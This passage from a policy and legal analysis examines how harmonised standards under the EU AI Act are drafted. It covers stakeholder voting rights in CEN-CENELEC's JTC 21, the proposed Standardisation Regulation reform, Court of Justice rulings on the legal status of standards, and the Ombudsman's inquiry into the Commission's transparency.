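| A permanent team in the Commission to assess standards (ANEC) | A Centre of Excellence to coordinate standardisation work |
| Other drafting bodies, if they include unions (ETUC) | Other standards developers, under certain conditions |
| A veto or binding opinions (ECOS) | Neither, in the Commission's published summary |

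The participation duties could matter most, because they extend to the national bodies, whose committees decide the votes. They cover participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. A duty to "ensure" participation would be stronger than the current Regulation, which requires European standards organisations to "encourage and facilitate" it. But a national body might satisfy even that duty by offering a seat, even if no union can afford to fill it.

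Free access lets a consumer group read and criticise a finished standard, but by then only a revision can change the text.

ΕΕΛΛΑΚ also describes a new transparency rule under which standards organisations would have to publish a list of all the stakeholders who took part in developing each standard. For JTC 21, the list would replace a voluntary questionnaire and a campaign group's count with a complete record of participants, but it would settle the argument about consultants only if it also named their clients. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that pressure for openness is also coming from outside the reform.

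### Who would decide if CEN and CENELEC did not?

According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, perhaps the most important change is that the Commission could send standardisation requests to developers other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. EUbusiness describes the power more narrowly, as a way for others to contribute to technical work when needs are urgent or highly specialised. The difference matters greatly for voting because the rule that reserves decisions for national bodies binds only the three European standards organisations. If the Commission gave an AI request to a consortium of companies, consumers could also lose their route through the national bodies, unless the new Regulation set an equivalent rule for the consortium.

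Open-source groups welcome the change. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technologies, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly from the proposal. Much of the important standards work in computing takes place outside the three official organisations, and some communities may find it easier to take part there. SBS and its partners fear fragmentation, and small firms and large manufacturers largely agree on this point. Before the proposal, Orgalim had argued that consortia should feed their work into the existing organisations because industry was already short of experts.

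They also agree on common specifications, which the Commission presents as a targeted fallback. SBS, SMEunited and EBC want them strictly as a last resort, and Orgalim says they reduce transparency and inclusiveness. KAN, the German body for occupational safety in standardisation, has also been critical of them, as its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* shows, so manufacturers aren't the only critics.

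A separate simplification package, Omnibus IV, contains a different procedure for common specifications, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) had warned in *Common Specifications* that adopting such rules before the wider reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty.

Replacing standards with common specifications would still leave the four groups without a vote. The AI Act requires the Commission to consult an advisory forum when it drafts common specifications, but the Commission is free to disagree with the forum. A group that trusts the Commission more than it trusts industry might still prefer common specifications, but it would give up its day-to-day drafting role in JTC 21.

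### Reactions so far, and what happens next

SBS and its partners have two worries about money. The proposal seems to limit the role of small-business representatives to "standardisation activities in support of Union legislation", and they want the EU to keep funding the organisations themselves as well as experts' work on international standards. They also fear that the cost of making standards free will come out of the budget for participation. (Their statement refers to "Annex II stakeholder organisations", apparently because the proposal renumbers the annexes.)

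The narrower role would matter less for the AI Act's standards, because the Commission requested those, than for others. But many European standards begin in ISO or IEC. If SBS could no longer pay experts to work there, it would often join the discussion after others had written the first draft.

The three organisations also saw benefits for SMEs. SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, said that giving legal effect to technical specifications could bring small firms the presumption of conformity sooner. These specifications are quicker to produce and could be used while a full standard is still being prepared. But CEN's technical specifications do not normally go through a public enquiry, so a faster route for small firms could give consumer groups and unions less chance to comment.

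SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with the same two partners, still welcomes the proposal's objectives but shifts the emphasis by calling for stronger representation of small firms.

The proposal is now with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and both must agree on a text before it can become law. Governments have begun to form their positions. Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026) lists the organisations that the Swedish government asked for comments on 6 November. CEN and CENELEC had already presented their view of their future role to a Council working party in October 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *CEN-CENELEC role in the ESS after the Revision of 1025/2012*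 (2025).

Any change is likely to come too late for most of the first AI standards. The 2012 Regulation took almost 17 months from proposal to adoption, and the 2022 amendment, a much shorter text, took about 10. At those speeds, the new Regulation would be adopted between August 2027 and early March 2028, while the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. Even if Parliament added voting rights, the four groups would probably vote mainly on revisions of the AI standards.

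## Does EU law require wider participation?

EU law already requires CEN and CENELEC to help consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms take part in standardisation. It does not require them to give these groups a vote, and paragraph 2a forbids them from doing so when they adopt requested standards. A legal argument for voting rights therefore has to rest on the EU treaties, which rank above the Standardisation Regulation. It usually starts from two rulings in which the Court of Justice called harmonised standards part of EU law.

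### What the legislation says about taking part

Article 5 of the Standardisation Regulation lists the stages at which the standards organisations must encourage and facilitate participation. These include the acceptance of new work, technical discussion, comments on drafts and the revision of existing standards, but not the final ballot.

Article 40 of the AI Act probably creates no right that the Standardisation Regulation lacks, although it sounds stronger. It requires participants in standardisation to seek to improve its governance, "ensuring a balanced representation of interests", but refers back to the Regulation for how to do this.

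The European Commission's standardisation request for AI also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of small firms and societal groups. A poor report would embarrass them, but it would not give ETUC any rights.

### James Elliott and the status of standards

The first ruling arose from a dispute over crushed rock from Irish Asphalt, which James Elliott Construction, a building firm, used under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the firm spent €1.5 million on repairs. Ireland's High Court found that pyrite in the rock had caused the damage and that the rock's sulphur content did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242:2002. When Irish Asphalt appealed, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice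 whether that court had the power to interpret such a standard.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it had jurisdiction to interpret harmonised standards. A harmonised standard determines whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity, so it has legal effects even though manufacturers may prove compliance in other ways. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard, the standard "forms part of EU law". This was true even though a private organisation had written the text, because the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored" the work.

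This did little to settle the dispute over the rock. The Court added that the standard did not bind the Irish courts on how or when to test the rock in a contract case.

The Court treated a private text as EU law because of the Commission's control over the process, and did not examine who had sat on CEN's committee. It did not discuss who should draft standards or vote on them, and it left open whether a flawed drafting procedure could make a standard invalid.

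### The right to read a standard

The second ruling was about access to documents. In 2018, the Commission refused to give two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021. The higher court then annulled the refusal, according to the press release *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024).

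EU institutions can normally withhold a document to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The Court found such an interest because the toy standards form part of EU law. It based this finding on the principles of the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance, according to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), a summary from an intellectual property law site.

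The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards*, written for Germany's economics ministry in 2020, argued that the phrase "part of Union law" in the 2016 ruling related only to the Court's power to give preliminary rulings, which answer questions from national courts. That reading is hard to maintain now that the Court has relied on the same status to decide a case about access to standards. Leibrock (2025) still considers the legal status of standards unclear, although the rulings have brought an answer closer.

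In April 2026, the Court went further on access in a case about cigarettes. An EU directive limits their emissions of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide and refers to ISO standards for the measurements. A Dutch court had found that the ISO method took too little account of smokers partly blocking the filter. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) reports that the anti-smoking foundation behind the case must have free access to the standards, at the EU's expense. But the foundation had already obtained the text, so it could not insist on a different method of measurement, and its right to read the standard gave it no say over the content.

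Some questions about access also remain open. CEN and CENELEC (2026) stress that the Court has "once again" not ruled on whether copyright exists in standards. ISO and IEC have challenged the Commission over the disclosure of international standards, arguing that it should have consulted them first (*Case T-631/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

### From "part of EU law" to a right to vote

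An argument from these rulings to voting rights would have to run roughly like this:

1. A harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference.
2. Under the rule of law, people must therefore be able to read it.
3. The same principles apply to the drafting, so that must be open as well.
4. Open drafting must include the people whom the standard affects, or organisations that represent them.
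5. Those organisations must have a vote as well as a hearing.

The Court has accepted only two of the listed claims: that cited standards are EU law and that people must be able to read them.

The treaties' duties of openness and consultation apply to EU institutions and agencies, and CEN is neither, so extending openness to the drafting of standards needs a further argument. One could argue that the duties apply to the text, whoever writes it. A more promising argument is that the Commission manages the process and so must make CEN and CENELEC respect the duties on its behalf. This fits the Court's emphasis on the Commission's role.

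A right to vote is harder to derive from EU law than a right to be heard. Even when the EU legislates directly, the treaties require its institutions to consult representative associations but give those associations no vote in Parliament or the Council. Applying the same principle to standards would give the consumer group ANEC a right to be heard, which it largely has already.

The best precedent for a stronger requirement is probably a 1998 case about parental leave. Employers' and workers' federations had negotiated an agreement that the Council turned into law without Parliament's participation. The EU's lower court said that when Parliament takes no part, the people must participate in some other way, in that case through representative employers' and workers' organisations. But UEAPME (now SMEunited), which had sued over its exclusion from the talks, lost because the signatories were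 representative enough between them.

A court could quite easily distinguish AI standards from that case, because Parliament adopted the AI Act and can formally object to a standard. Parliament and the Council also deliberately reserved these decisions for national bodies, so the Court would have to hold that paragraph 2a itself breaches the treaties, which seems very unlikely.

### Should private bodies decide questions about rights?

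Legal scholarship on AI standards is mostly about whether private organisations should be making these decisions at all, rather than who should take part in them. How much more often recruitment software may wrongly reject women than men is a question about equality, whereas a sulphur limit for crushed rock is largely a technical matter.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that standardisation was arguably where the real rule-making under the draft AI Act would happen. Martin Ebers argued that standardising AI involves ethical and legal decisions that need political debate and that the EU cannot outsource to private bodies. Galvagna found that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. When Corporate Europe Observatory raised the issue, the European Commission (2025) accepted that putting fundamental rights into product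 safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

In theory, standards should not interpret rights, since one criterion in the Commission's checklist for assessing them is that they should avoid interpreting legal requirements. The Ombudsman nevertheless expected CEN and CENELEC to face "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems. This is more realistic, because the AI Act doesn't specify how accurate a system must be or how much bias is acceptable, and a standard precise enough to test against has to set some of those limits.

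This kind of discretion raises a constitutional problem. Under the Meroni doctrine, which dates from a 1958 judgment, EU institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies if they supervise how those powers are used, but they may not delegate wide discretion to make policy. Before the Court decided James Elliott, Medzmariashvili discussed the legality of delegating rule-making to the standards bodies in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards*. The James Elliott judgment does not mention Meroni.

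Defenders of the system can reply that the Commission delegates very little. It writes the request, follows the drafting and decides whether to give the finished standard legal effect, while Parliament and national governments can file formal objections. The Commission says it has also tightened its procedures since James Elliott, for example with a new template for requests and guidance for the officials who check standards. (It lists its handbook on standardisation among these steps, although the edition it cites dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.)

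This reply is stronger the more closely the Commission examines the choices inside a standard. The Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content if the drafting followed EU law and the text meets the legal requirements. If the amount of bias a standard allows counts as technical content, the private committee has in effect made that decision. The Meroni objection is much weaker if the Commission is willing to refuse a standard for allowing too much bias.

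Formal objections add less. Parliament and national governments can raise them before or after citation, but the Commission decides the outcome.

Giving the four groups votes would not solve a Meroni problem, because the committee would still be private. The proposed legal remedies tend towards public control or a smaller role for standards. *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) reports that Parliament responded to the James Elliott ruling by calling for more control and accountability. Ebers wants political debate on the value choices, and Galvagna looks to common specifications. Neither makes votes for stakeholder groups the main remedy. The closest proposal, a veto or binding opinions, came from ECOS, which would hold that power itself.

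Courts could also provide some control. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expects the *James Elliott* judgment to draw the EU's judges further into standardisation. For instance, a job applicant who sues over biased recruitment software could obtain a ruling on what a cited AI standard means. But the ruling would come years after the standard was drafted, and only if someone could afford to bring the case.

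### Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of AI standards, relying on both Court rulings. It had earlier sent the Commission a research paper in which an outside lawyer argued that standardisation must follow the rule-of-law principles in the treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including rights to participate.

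The complaint asked the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy. It did not ask for stakeholder groups to get a vote. The Commission answered the main demands in February 2026.

| Demand | Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the affiliations of the experts | It does not have them; CEN-CENELEC's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
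| Make consultants declare their interests and clients | Expert-group rules do not suit standardisation |
| Publish minutes and working documents | Disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests |
| Improve the balance of interests | Inclusiveness is already a priority, and industry's central role is reasonable |

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions and a request to inspect documents. The opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, responded to the Commission's statement, in its January reply to the campaigners, that it was not responsible for the content that standards organisations produce "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law, because the Court had referred in James Elliott to "detailed monitoring" by the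 Commission.

The European Commission partly conceded the point, saying it "fully recognises" its responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the final drafts. The Court's phrase described the Commission's 1998 order for standards on crushed rock, so the Commission could have argued that the duty was not a general one. Accepting it made it easier for critics to hold the Commission to account for how JTC 21 works.

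The Commission took the view that the public has a right of access to a standard only once it has been cited. A draft gives nobody a presumption of conformity, so in the Commission's view it has no legal effects and is not yet part of EU law. The 2024 ruling therefore does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. This is a fair reading of the Court's decision, but it means that the public's right to see a standard begins when the chance to influence it has largely passed. The Commission pointed out that anyone can comment during the enquiry.

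No AI standard had been cited when the Commission replied. EN 18286 was cited in October 2026, so by the Commission's reasoning the finished text is now part of EU law, though the minutes of the meetings that produced it are not.

Five officials in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform, which complicates the Commission's claim that it does not hold the committee's minutes. The Court may eventually have to decide whether having access to a document amounts to holding it.

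The Commission's objection to expert-group rules is weaker. It argued that members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers and deprive JTC 21 of their expertise. But that rule is aimed at people the Commission appoints in a personal capacity. Companies can sit in the same groups openly, as organisations with an interest. Working group experts in JTC 21 also serve in a personal capacity, so the Commission could not copy the rules word for word, but it could require disclosure without excluding anyone. The Commission said of disclosure only that its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed.

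### The Ombudsman's decision

By April 2026, the inquiry had narrowed mainly to transparency. In a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to make the process inclusive. Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on whether an overriding public interest might also require disclosure of minutes, agendas and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal instruments the Commission had to make the standards organisations more open.

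The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary on the case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. On inclusiveness, the summary records only that the Commission is working to improve civil society's participation. It does not mention voting rights or a required balance of interests.

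Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. The press release two days later used firmer language, stating that the Ombudsman had asked the Commission to "ensure" action by the organisations that develop the standards. The two texts are compatible because the Ombudsman can suggest improvements without finding that an institution has done anything wrong. The Commission does not have to follow these suggestions.

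The Commission already uses the standardisation request to demand reports on participation, and it could probably use the next request to ask for published lists of participants. Its October 2026 proposal would make such lists compulsory.

The decision leaves the legal question about drafts open, because only the EU courts can settle it. A new request for JTC 21's minutes would be the most direct way to bring the question to court. Corporate Europe Observatory requested the minutes in May 2025 but did not ask the Commission to reconsider its negative answer, which it had to do before going to court.
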